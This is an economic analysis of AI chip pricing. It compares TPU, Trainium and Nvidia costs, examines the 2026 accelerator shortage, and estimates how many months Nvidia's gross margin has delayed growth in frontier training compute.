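How much useful compute a developer gets from Trainium depends heavily on the developer's engineers. Amazon claims that developers training mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, get 20% to 30% utilisation from Trainium3 with standard software and 40% or more with code written by hand for the chip. Moving from 25% to 40% would cut the cost of a useful FLOP by 38%, as large a saving as many of those in the table above. The cost of moving data to and from memory also matters. SemiAnalysis says in *Amazon's AI Resurgence* that Trainium2 lags Nvidia in many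 respects but moves this data cheaply, which suits Anthropic's reinforcement learning.

These comparisons go out of date quickly, because a one-generation lead can outweigh the whole difference in margins. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that in early tests, Nvidia's Vera Rubin ran one model at five times the GB200's performance per dollar. Google and Amazon also have new chips coming.

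### What a TPU costs Google to use

SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* estimates that a TPU v7 costs Google $1.03 an hour. The test results above imply a cost of about $1.21 an hour for an outside developer that buys the chip, and Patel and colleagues put Anthropic's rental price at $1.60 an hour. Any of these could be the right figure to use, depending on the purpose.

When Google decides how many more TPUs to build, it should use its own cost of $1.03 per TPU-hour. When it decides whether its researchers should use a TPU that a customer wants to rent, it should also count the rental income it would give up. If Anthropic would pay $1.60 for an hour on that TPU, using the hour for a training experiment costs Google close to $1.60, whatever the chip cost to make. Google's low production costs therefore make the company richer but may not make its researchers' experiments much cheaper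 than Anthropic's.

This matters most when Google can't easily add capacity. In late 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that Google could not deploy TPUs as fast as it wanted, mainly because it lacked power. It was also slow to sign up outside data center owners, with negotiations sometimes taking three years. Google now rents some capacity from SpaceX, which suggests that it can't get all the compute it wants at $1.03 an hour.

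Amazon also still buys from Nvidia. In its first-quarter 2026 results, Amazon said it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips in the past year, over half of them Trainium, and that it would deploy more than a million Nvidia GPUs starting in 2026. Many cloud customers have software written for Nvidia's chips and still ask for them.

### Who trains on what

Google trained Gemini 3 and every earlier Gemini model entirely on its TPUs. Ibarra and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that every generation of Gemini runs on TPUs.

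Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, on several kinds of hardware, including TPUs. In October 2025, it and Google confirmed a deal in which Anthropic committed to more than a million TPUs, mainly for training. Amazon has also agreed to supply up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity for training and running Anthropic's models. Much of this capacity is for future use, so it can't explain the quality of the models Anthropic has already released.

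OpenAI depends mostly on Nvidia. It trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, with 400,000 more on the way, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). It also serves the fastest version of Astra on Blackwell, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog. OpenAI has agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, but it won't start to arrive until 2027.

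### Did cheaper compute buy a lead?

Any lead that companies gained from relying on custom chips didn't last. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues called Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 the two best models in the world, and both came from companies that relied heavily on custom chips. By September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its coding index at less than half the cost per task (Beliūnas, 2026, *How to Use GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI Model Jensen Huang Called AGI*). The index covers only coding, though coding is among the most commercially important abilities.

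Google's longer history is also evidence against a large effect. Google put TPUs into production in 2016, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months before Google announced its competitor, Gemini Ultra. Much cheaper compute was evidently not enough to put Google ahead during those years.

A smaller effect would be hard to detect. The savings in the table above would give Anthropic 1.3 to 2.1 times as much compute for the same money, and Google 1.6 to 2.6 times. Frontier training compute is growing 4.2-fold a year, so those multiples would equal a lead of roughly two to six months for Anthropic and four to eight for Google, if all their compute came from TPUs and everything else were equal. Developers release new models so often, and tests of ability are so noisy, that a lead of a few months could easily go undetected.

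Developers also differ in how much they can spend on compute. Google can pay for it with advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic had more similar revenues in spring 2026, when both were reportedly approaching $30 billion a year, but each can also raise money from investors. A developer that raises 60% more for compute can buy about as much as a rival that pays 37% less per unit.

OpenAI may not face the full cost disadvantage of buying Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that it saved about 30% on its Nvidia hardware because it could credibly threaten to use TPUs. If so, OpenAI and the companies that design their own chips both avoid Nvidia's usual margin, in different ways, and it is much less surprising that their models are similar.

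The effects of a company's hardware are hard to separate from those of its engineers' skill. Anthropic can use TPUs efficiently partly because it hired engineers who had worked on them at Google, and their skill might well have given it an advantage on Nvidia's chips too. Patel and colleagues also say that between May 2024 and November 2025 OpenAI did not complete a full-scale pretraining run (the long first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) that led to a widely used new frontier model. They treat this as a technical failure, not a shortage of money. Anyone comparing the companies in late 2025 could easily have mistaken the results of that failure for the effect of expensive GPUs.

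Better algorithms can save as much money as cheaper chips, because a developer whose model needs half as many operations can pay twice as much for each one and spend the same in total. Astra's cost per task was less than half of Fable 5's for the same coding score, even though OpenAI probably paid more for each unit of compute. The cost per task is based on the prices developers charge, so some of the difference may come from different profit margins.

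When each company got its chips may have mattered more than what it paid for them. Jassy said in October 2026 that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as soon as it was ready (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). In such a market, a developer that ordered early and paid Nvidia's full price could train a model before a rival that was still waiting for cheaper chips.

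## Would cheaper accelerators have meant more compute for training?

Cheaper accelerators would probably have added little to total training compute in 2026, because Nvidia was already selling about as many as its suppliers could make. They would probably have added some in 2024 and 2025, when supply was less tight, and they could add more once suppliers had time to build new factories. The effect depends on how much more compute buyers would want at a lower price and how much more the industry could make.

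### What buyers would do with the savings

Halving Nvidia's GPU prices would cut the cost of building a data center by about 20%. A developer with a fixed budget would then buy 25% more compute (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). A developer that needed a fixed amount of compute would instead spend 20% less. Companies filling a building with a limited power connection are often in this second group, because they can't use more chips than they can power.

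Other developers might keep buying until another dollar of compute brought in only a dollar. How much more they bought would depend on how quickly the returns to compute fall. Economists describe such responses with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought for a 1% change in price, ignoring the minus sign. If the elasticity *ε* is the same at every price, and *c* is the fractional cut in total cost, then:

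*compute bought, relative to now = (1 − c)^(−ε)*

| Elasticity | Compute bought after a 20% cut in cost | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed target) | 1.00 times | 0.80 times |
| 0.5 | 1.12 times | 0.89 times |
| 1 (fixed budget) | 1.25 times | 1.00 times |
| 1.5 | 1.40 times | 1.12 times |
| 2 | 1.56 times | 1.25 times |

A developer that compares returns with costs could fall anywhere in this table. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount to it, the value of an amount of compute *C* is *A* × ln *C* for some constant *A*, and one more unit is worth *A* ÷ *C*. The developer stops buying when that equals the price *p*, so its total spending, *p* × *C*, is always *A*, as if it had a fixed budget. If each doubling is worth more than the last, the developer spends more as compute gets cheaper and buys more than 25% extra. If each doubling is worth less than the last, it buys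 less than 25% extra.

Anthropic's recent revenue growth suggests that extra compute has become more valuable. Its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, more than five times its level five months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Better models explain much of that growth, so we can't infer from it how much more compute Anthropic would have bought at a lower price.

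### How fixed are AI budgets?

A common view is that frontier developers raise as much money as they can and spend it on the largest system they can buy. On this view, a company that could put at most $140 billion into one training system would use cheaper chips to build a larger system rather than to spend less.

The history of spending fits this view. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Each dollar bought more computation over that period, and neither company responded by spending less. But both would probably have increased their spending even if chips had not improved, so these figures can't be used to estimate an elasticity either.

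The hyperscalers' budgets have also proved flexible. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, grew about 23% a year. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow, and Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

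At that point, a company that could spend only what it earned would have to slow down, but the five have turned to borrowing, selling shares and large leases (FactSet, 2026). Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder. Analysts' average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). Amazon's cash flow after capital spending fell to $1.2 billion in the year to the first quarter, from about $26 billion a year earlier. However, some of the increase in budgets may have paid for more expensive memory rather than more compute.

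AI developers have less cash, but they too have found lenders. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to spend $50 billion on American data centers. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of TPUs. Broadcom, Google's chip partner, agreed to support $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of the supported debt pays 5.75% interest. The unsupported $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, and its lenders can recover their money only after the other lenders do.

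Paying 8.5% interest instead of 5.75% would raise the yearly payments on a five-year loan by only about 8%, so high interest rates alone would be unlikely to stop a developer from building. For financing to do so, lenders would have to refuse larger loans. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term.

By contrast, The Information described capital as the primary bottleneck after a panel discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out GPUs and borrow heavily to buy them, so they may well be right about their own part of the industry. Nvidia also says the leading AI developers are outgrowing their balance sheets, which is why it helps some of them raise money.

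An elasticity of around 1 therefore seems a reasonable guess for frontier developers. It would be higher for developers with eager lenders and lower for those waiting for power. At an elasticity of 1, a 20% fall in cost would make developers want 25% more compute, but they might not be able to get it.

### A market with a shortage

Suppose buyers have $600 billion to spend on data centers this year. Each gigawatt costs $40 billion, including $16 billion for GPUs that cost Nvidia $4 billion to make. Buyers want 15 gigawatts, but memory makers can supply enough memory for only 12. The table shows what happens at three GPU prices if everything else still costs $24 billion per gigawatt.

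| GPU price per gigawatt | Total cost per gigawatt | Capacity buyers want | Capacity built with memory for 12 GW | Nvidia's gross profit on 12 GW | Capacity built with memory for 20 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $26 billion | $50 billion | 12 GW | 12 GW | $264 billion | 12 GW |
| $16 billion | $40 billion | 15 GW | 12 GW | $144 billion | 15 GW |
| $8 billion | $32 billion | 18.75 GW | 12 GW | $48 billion | 18.75 GW |

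If there is only enough memory for 12 gigawatts of GPUs, halving the GPU price from $16 billion to $8 billion per gigawatt moves $96 billion from Nvidia to its customers but adds no capacity. Unfilled orders rise from 3 gigawatts to 6.75. If there is enough memory for 20 gigawatts, the same price cut raises construction by 25%.

The market-clearing price is the price at which buyers want exactly as much as suppliers can provide. When memory limits output to 12 gigawatts, that price is $26 billion, which would give Nvidia a gross margin of 85%. At any lower price, some customers have to wait.

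Buyers might not keep the whole $96 billion. After the price cut they would have spent only $384 billion of their $600 billion, and could use the rest to compete for memory, building sites or capacity that cloud companies already own. Some of the saving would then go to memory makers, landlords and cloud companies. But buyers might also spend some of it on gas turbines or faster grid connections, which would add compute wherever power was the limit.

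### Counting chips instead of dollars

The spending identity starts with a developer's budget. A different identity starts with the factories:

*training compute = FLOP/s per mm² of chip × mm² of chips in use × share used for the run × utilisation × training time*

Growth in training compute can be calculated without using accelerator prices. Suppose that each year chips become 1.35 times as fast per square millimetre, the total chip area in use grows 1.65-fold, and the share of that area used by one training run grows 1.5-fold. Training compute would then grow about 3.3-fold a year, even if utilisation and training time stayed the same.

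Both identities are always true because they count the same computation in different ways, but they can lead people to different conclusions. People who start from the budget tend to take the price as given and assume that chips will be available, while those who start from the factories tend to assume that buyers will pay for whatever the factories make. The budget is usually the better starting point for a single developer, and the factories for all developers together.

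In a shortage, a lower price doesn't change the speed of the chips or the total chip area produced, so it can increase training compute only by increasing the share that goes to training. That share could grow a lot. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and estimates that OpenAI's data centers have capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. GPT-6 Astra was trained on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or roughly 15% of that capacity. OpenAI could therefore run a much larger training job without buying more chips, but it would have to serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments.

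It isn't clear that a lower price for everyone would increase the share of chips used for frontier training, because companies that use chips to serve customers would get the same discount and want more chips. If Nvidia raised its price until demand matched supply, the chips would go to the buyers willing to pay the most, and frontier developers might well be among them. Keeping the price low could reduce their share if Nvidia used the resulting shortage to spread its chips among more customers.

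### From packaging to power, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, advanced packaging was the main limit on the supply of accelerators. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in September of that year that the company could meet only about 80% of demand for such packaging. He expected the shortage to last about a year and a half.

The largest buyers could have spent more in 2023. Hyperscalers' capital spending fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, then rose to $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. These totals include warehouses and ordinary servers, so AI spending may have risen in 2023 even though the total fell. Still, companies that would spend 56% more the following year were not short of money, so a lower H100 price in 2023 would mostly have saved them money. A discount would have mattered more to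 a small developer such as Anthropic, which had only $433 million to spend on compute that year, but any extra H100s it bought would have left fewer for other buyers.

Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) write in *AI Value Capture* that power had become the main worry by 2024, followed by memory in 2025. They base this partly on which companies' shares did best, and call it a sweeping generalisation. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so they are only indirect evidence of what data centers lack.

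Rental prices are more direct evidence. The price of a one-year H100 contract reached its lowest point in October 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a severe general shortage. The low price doesn't prove that chips were plentiful, because H100 rents would have fallen anyway as cloud companies installed Blackwell chips that did more work per dollar. Some companies also faced shortages, including Google, which lacked the electrical power to install all the TPUs it wanted.

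Cheaper accelerators would probably have added the most compute in this period. Companies with spare power could have bought more of them, and those without it could have replaced their old chips sooner, since each new generation does more work per watt. But suppliers were already increasing output very quickly and were unlikely to have been able to make another 25% on top. The extra compute would probably have been well below what buyers with fixed budgets wanted.

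### The shortage of 2026

Nvidia now says that supply limits its sales. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the fiscal year ending in January 2028. Colette Kress, the finance chief, called this a supply-constrained outlook and expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that fiscal year. Fortune (2026) reported that demand was growing at 100%. At those rates, customers who bought $100 of products this year would want $200 next year and get about $170, leaving 15% of the demand unmet.

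Nvidia has since found some more supply, as its new forecast of 75% revenue growth in fiscal 2028 shows. But Kress, its chief financial officer, said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return*, 2026).

The shortage affects several inputs. Huang told investors that it extended from memory and silicon to the suppliers of data centers under construction, Manufacturing Dive reported. In May, Nishball and colleagues expected TSMC's N3 process, which is used to make some of the most advanced chips, to run at more than 100% of its rated capacity in the second half of the year. Factories for DRAM, the memory chips used in high-bandwidth memory, were already running above 90%. Memory prices had risen sixfold in a year.

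When several inputs are scarce, relieving one shortage may do little. Extra memory is no use without processors to attach it to, and finished accelerators still need a building and power. A lower GPU price does even less, because it doesn't relieve any of these shortages.

Nvidia's account may overstate the gap between demand and supply, which could be smaller than 15%. A company has good reason to tell investors that demand exceeds supply, and customers who expect to receive only part of an order often ask for more than they need.

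Independent evidence still points to a real shortage. By May 2026, the price of a one-year H100 rental had risen 40% from its October 2025 low. The H100 came out in 2022 and would normally have lost value as better chips appeared, but developers bid up its price because they could not get enough newer ones. Anthropic's server capacity was also falling behind demand that spring, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

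Anthropic may have run short of compute partly because it was cautious about ordering it. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and a company that orders too little can run short even when factories could make more chips. But if caution had been the only cause, Anthropic could have rented more capacity without pushing up the price of four-year-old chips.

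### Why Nvidia might charge less than buyers would pay

A price that leaves orders unfilled is below the market-clearing level. How far below depends on how buyers would respond to a higher price. If they have fixed budgets, the total cost of a data center would have to rise by 18% to reduce demand from $200 of products to $170. GPUs make up about 39% of that cost, so their price would have to rise by about 45%, raising Nvidia's margin on them from 75% to 83%. If the elasticity of demand is 2, GPU prices would have to rise by about 22%. Nvidia could apparently have charged more in 2026 and sold just as many chips.

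Nishball and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing two generations of hardware. They estimated that capital cost per watt would rise only about 2%, from $37.4 for the GB300 to $38.1 for Vera Rubin, while performance per watt more than doubled. The capital cost of a given amount of performance would therefore roughly halve. In their view, Nvidia still priced its products as though customers were becoming less willing to pay for a unit of compute, when the success of AI agents had made them willing to pay more.

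Nvidia may earn more from each site even though the cost per watt is nearly flat. It puts its possible revenue per gigawatt at $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, partly because it now sells more of the processors and networking equipment around the GPU. The $40 billion is more than the entire capital cost of a gigawatt at $38.1 per watt, so the two estimates must count different equipment or measure power differently.

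Nvidia has also raised prices since Nishball and colleagues wrote, effective in the quarter that begins on 1 February 2027. It still expects its gross margin to fall to between 72% and 73% in the fiscal year that starts that day, so the increases look like a way to recover part of the higher cost of memory. They are not expected to clear the queue, since Nvidia forecasts that the shortage will last through that year.

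Simple monopoly theory also suggests that something is holding the price down. A seller with spare capacity makes the most profit when its gross margin equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand. A 75% margin, which means charging four times the production cost, would therefore maximize profit at an elasticity of about 1.33. But if buyers have fixed budgets for data centers and no alternative to Nvidia, raising GPU prices by 1% would reduce their purchases by only about 0.39%. With demand this unresponsive to price, a seller would charge much more than four times its production cost, and a shortage would give it even more reason to raise the price.

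One likely reason Nvidia charges less than the market would bear is that customers have alternatives. They can't switch quickly, but they can design their own chips over several years, as Google and Amazon have done. If Nvidia charged the maximum in 2026, that could reduce its sales in 2029. OpenAI reportedly got a discount of about 30% because it could threaten to use Google's TPUs.

Nishball and colleagues say that antitrust regulators are also a concern for Nvidia when it prices GPUs, but not when it prices memory. Vera Rubin's ordinary memory comes in removable modules, which Nvidia can price separately from the rest of the system. They think Nvidia could reasonably charge a 60% margin on these modules without changing GPU prices.

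Nvidia already charges some customers more for networking equipment. In a survey by Nishball and colleagues, neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) paid up to twice as much as hyperscalers for one of Nvidia's switches. In their example, a neocloud's networking cost 94% more than a hyperscaler's, which raised the total capital cost by 10%. Nvidia can therefore collect part of what buyers would pay for GPUs without raising the price of a GPU. It has also begun to support some neoclouds' projects in return for a share of their rental income, so it will earn more when rents are high.

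Fixed prices may also lag behind a fast-moving market for ordinary commercial reasons. Nvidia took many orders long before delivery, and customers planning large data centers would be reluctant to sign if the price could jump in the meantime.

As long as Nvidia charges less than the market-clearing price, part of the value of scarce chips goes to its customers. A cloud company that bought H100s at the old price and rents them out at the new, higher one keeps the difference. A further cut in Nvidia's margin would increase these gains without adding chips, so in 2026 the margin mostly determined who profited from the shortage.

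### How prices affect future supply

Factories take years to build, so supply responds to prices slowly. The price elasticity of supply is the percentage increase in output when suppliers receive 1% more for it. It is close to zero when every factory is full, and rises as companies have time to build. If *η* is the elasticity of supply and both elasticities are constant, the formula for the effect of a price cut becomes:

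*compute built, relative to now = (1 − c)^(−εη ÷ (ε + η))*

Here *c* is the cut in buyers' costs before suppliers respond. As orders grow, makers of memory, wafers and power equipment raise their prices, which reduces the saving. The table shows the result of an initial 20% cut.

| Elasticity of demand | Supply fixed | Supply elasticity of 1 | Supply elasticity of 3 | Unlimited supply at the same cost |
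|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 times | 1.08 times | 1.10 times | 1.12 times |
| 1 | 1.00 times | 1.12 times | 1.18 times | 1.25 times |
| 2 | 1.00 times | 1.16 times | 1.31 times | 1.56 times |

The formula assumes that the market clears both before and after the price cut. If customers are already queuing, additional supply goes to them first, so the formula overstates what a price cut would add.

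Some of the additional supply can come from other industries. AI chips were once only a small part of the most advanced factories' output, so their production could grow by replacing chips for phones and computers, as fast as packaging and memory allowed. Some of the memory in Nvidia's systems still comes from the same supply as the memory in phones, and a high price for it encourages its makers to sell more to AI companies. A cut in Nvidia's margin raises the price memory makers receive only if buyers' extra demand leads to larger orders or higher bids for memory.

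Once AI has taken most of the available capacity, output can grow only as fast as companies build new factories. They decide what to build based on the orders they expect, and a lower price for compute would encourage developers to order more in advance. Suppose a developer expects to earn $4 from every hour of compute it can use, but must commit to paying $2 an hour before it knows how many hours it will need. It should keep ordering until the chance that it will need another hour falls to 50%. At $1.60 an hour, it should continue until that chance falls to 40%, because the lower price makes it worth risking more idle capacity to avoid running short.

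A supplier will build for those customers only if it trusts that their orders are real. A long queue may not be enough, because customers can cancel and a factory lasts for decades. Firm commitments are more persuasive. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia now has supply agreements that run through the end of the decade.

Price would matter most if AI budgets stopped growing. If prices and margins stayed the same, a constant budget would buy more compute only as chips improved, at the long-run rate of about 1.3-fold a year. But factories planned during the boom would still be opening, and their owners would rather sell at a lower profit than leave them idle. Competition for limited money would then push margins down. If Nvidia's margin fell from 75% to 50%, buyers could get close to the full 25% of extra compute, because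 the chips would be available.

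## How much time has Nvidia's margin cost frontier AI?

If Nvidia had earned a 50% margin instead of 75%, frontier AI would probably be at most two or three months ahead of where it is now. The delay is short because frontier compute grows so fast that, within a few months, developers can buy as much at Nvidia's actual prices as they could have bought earlier at lower prices. The same margin would cause a much longer delay if AI budgets stopped growing.

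### From a price to a delay

Suppose training compute grows *g*-fold a year, and a lower price would have let developers buy *k* times as much on any given date. At the actual price, they reach that amount after a delay of:

*delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g*

If compute doubled every year and a lower price let buyers get twice as much, the higher price would delay scaling by one year. If Nvidia's margin were cut to 50%, the same money would buy about 1.24 times as much data center capacity. With compute growing 3.55-fold a year, the delay from the higher margin is ln(1.24) ÷ ln(3.55) = 0.215 ÷ 1.267 = 0.17 years, or about two months.

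The table gives the delay in months for several margins and growth rates. The multiples come from the earlier breakdown of construction costs.

| Nvidia's margin falls to | Compute per dollar | 5-fold growth a year | 3.55-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.17 times | 1.2 months | 1.5 months | 2.1 months | 5.6 months |
| 50% | 1.24 times | 1.6 months | 2.0 months | 2.8 months | 7.7 months |
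| 0% | 1.41 times | 2.6 months | 3.3 months | 4.5 months | 12.3 months |

Using the yearly cost of compute instead of the construction cost makes the delays for the 50% and 0% margins about a quarter longer. Even free GPUs would save less than five months at 3.55-fold growth, since developers would still pay for the rest of the data center.

These are upper estimates, because they assume that suppliers could make all the extra chips. If higher demand pushed up suppliers' prices and the cut to a 50% margin added only 12% to compute, the delay at 3.55-fold growth would be about one month. If suppliers could make no more chips, *k* would be 1 and the delay would be zero. The market in 2026 has been close to this supply limit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about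 tenfold.

### How fast is frontier compute growing?

The 3.55-fold rate comes from Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Nesov compared that system with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The newer system would be about 160 times as fast, which is 3.55-fold growth a year.

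Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a higher estimate, that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Most of the difference seems to come from longer training runs. Nesov measured the speed of the hardware, while Epoch AI counted all the operations in a run and found that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year. Multiplying Nesov's 3.55 by 1.4 gives about five.

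Training runs can't keep getting longer at that pace. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Unless developers then add chips faster, growth in training compute would fall back to roughly Nesov's rate.

The fivefold trend may also be out of date, because developers have disclosed little about their largest runs since early 2025. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Evidence from hardware suggests somewhat slower growth. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If growth is between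 3.3-fold and fivefold a year, a 75% margin instead of 50% delays frontier AI by 1.6 to 2.2 months.

The industry as a whole is growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may still be slowing, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. The total capacity of all AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

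OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's total, which they can't do forever. Together they probably used 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples, have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the delay caused by Nvidia earning a 75% margin instead of 50% rises to almost three months.

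### A steady margin and a rising one

A constant margin delays every milestone by the same amount of time. At 3.55-fold growth, a developer paying for a 75% margin would reach both 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP two months later than one paying for a 50% margin. The delay stays the same because, under a constant margin, the price of computation falls as fast as the cost of producing it. A higher margin leaves developers with less compute at any moment, but the amount grows at the same rate.

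The delay stays constant only if compute keeps growing at the same rate. If growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year, developers would take almost eight months instead of two to increase their compute by 24%, so milestones well after the slowdown would be delayed by almost eight months.

A change in Nvidia's margin affects growth only while the margin is changing. If the margin fell from 75% to 50% over five years, compute per dollar would rise by an extra 4.4% a year, and annual growth would rise from 3.55-fold to 3.71-fold. In the sixth year, growth would return to 3.55-fold, and developers would keep their two-month gain.

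Since 2022 the margin has moved in the other direction. The table combines figures from Nvidia (2023), the company's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* and, for the last two years, its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

| Fiscal year ending | Gross margin | Data center share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 64.9% | about 40% |
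| January 2023 | 56.9% | 56% |
| January 2024 | 72.7% | 78% |
| January 2025 | 75.0% | about 89% |
| January 2026 | 71.1% | about 90% |

The first year's share is calculated from the 41% growth in data center revenue that TechPowerUp reported for the second year. The last two shares are for Nvidia's computing and networking segment, which is nearly the same as its data center business.

Measuring the rise from the 56.9% margin would exaggerate it, because that year's costs included $2.17 billion of inventory charges, largely for excess older gaming and data center products, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results*. Without those charges, the margin would have been 65.0%, almost the same as the year before. A similar charge explains part of the dip in the year to January 2026. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip it sold in China, after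 the American government began to require an export license. Without that charge, the margin would have been about 73%. By the first quarter of the next fiscal year, the margin was back at 74.9%.

The underlying margin therefore rose from about 65% to 75% in two years and has changed little since. With production costs fixed, that rise makes prices 40% higher. Undoing it would cut GPU prices by 29% and the cost of a data center by 11%, so the same money would buy 13% more compute. At 3.55-fold annual growth, the rise delayed developers by about five weeks. It also made compute per dollar grow about 6% a year more slowly, but only for those two years.

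Even five weeks may be an overestimate, because Nvidia's mix of products changed at the same time. In the year to January 2022, about 60% of its revenue came from gaming and other products outside the data center. Data center products probably already had higher margins then. Nvidia said that a larger contribution from the data center partly offset the fall in its margin in the quarter ending in January 2023.

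If data center products had earned a gross margin of 77% throughout and everything else 57%, the shift in sales toward data center products would alone have raised Nvidia's gross margin from 65% to 75%. A 20-point gap is plausible, since operating income in the year to January 2026 was 67% of revenue in computing and networking and 41% in graphics. Those figures are only a rough guide to gross margins because they also reflect differences in research and other expenses.

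Nvidia's margin on the chips themselves may have risen more than its overall margin, because the company has shifted from selling chips to selling complete systems. Nvidia gave the move to full Blackwell systems as one reason for its lower margin in the year to January 2026. If the margin on a GPU rose from 65% to 80%, roughly what the B200 earns on its own, the delay would be 1.7 months at 3.55-fold growth. The rise in Nvidia's margin since 2022 has therefore probably delayed frontier AI by between zero and two months. The lower half of that range seems more likely, since a shortage of packaging limited the supply of chips for part of the period.

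### What if budgets stop growing?

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending more money. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates give compute growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to what is observed. On a logarithmic scale, rising budgets account for about three quarters of that growth.

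Nesov estimated that the cost of the largest training system was growing 2.35-fold a year, from $22–28 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered $140 billion borderline plausible, but thought $770 billion was probably out of reach unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, which he put at 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would take another 22 years to repeat the about 2,000-fold increase in training system speed that he expected between 2022 and 2028.

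One commenter on the essay expected compute per dollar to improve unusually fast before 2030, partly because Nvidia's margins would mostly disappear. That would cut the cost of a data center by 30% to 60%, depending on the share spent on GPUs. Another commenter suggested that Nesov had exaggerated the slowdown by assuming fixed profit margins, when slower investment should make them collapse, but acknowledged that this would happen only once.

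Nesov replied to the second commenter that avoidable chip margins made up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system, and that removing them would save 2.8 years out of 22.5. He added that Google already had most of this saving through its TPUs.

Nesov's reply is consistent with the formula, which gives 2.7 years for a 60% saving. But 60% is too high, because it assumes that Nvidia keeps 90% of the price of a server. With Nvidia's gross profit at 29% of the cost of a data center, removing it would shorten his forecast by about one year out of 22.5.

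A third commenter expected a one-time fourfold gain in compute per dollar by 2045 as Nvidia's margin gradually fell. That is about right for the chip alone if a 75% margin disappears completely, but a whole data center would gain only 1.41-fold. Spread over 20 years, a fourfold gain would add 7% a year to growth in compute, while a 1.41-fold gain would add less than 2%.

Nesov also argued that if margins fell soon, the extra growth would come in the 2020s and make the later slowdown look sharper. That is true of the growth rate, but developers would keep the extra compute. If margins fell to zero in 2027, developers would reach milestones due before the slowdown about three months earlier, and milestones due well after it about a year earlier.

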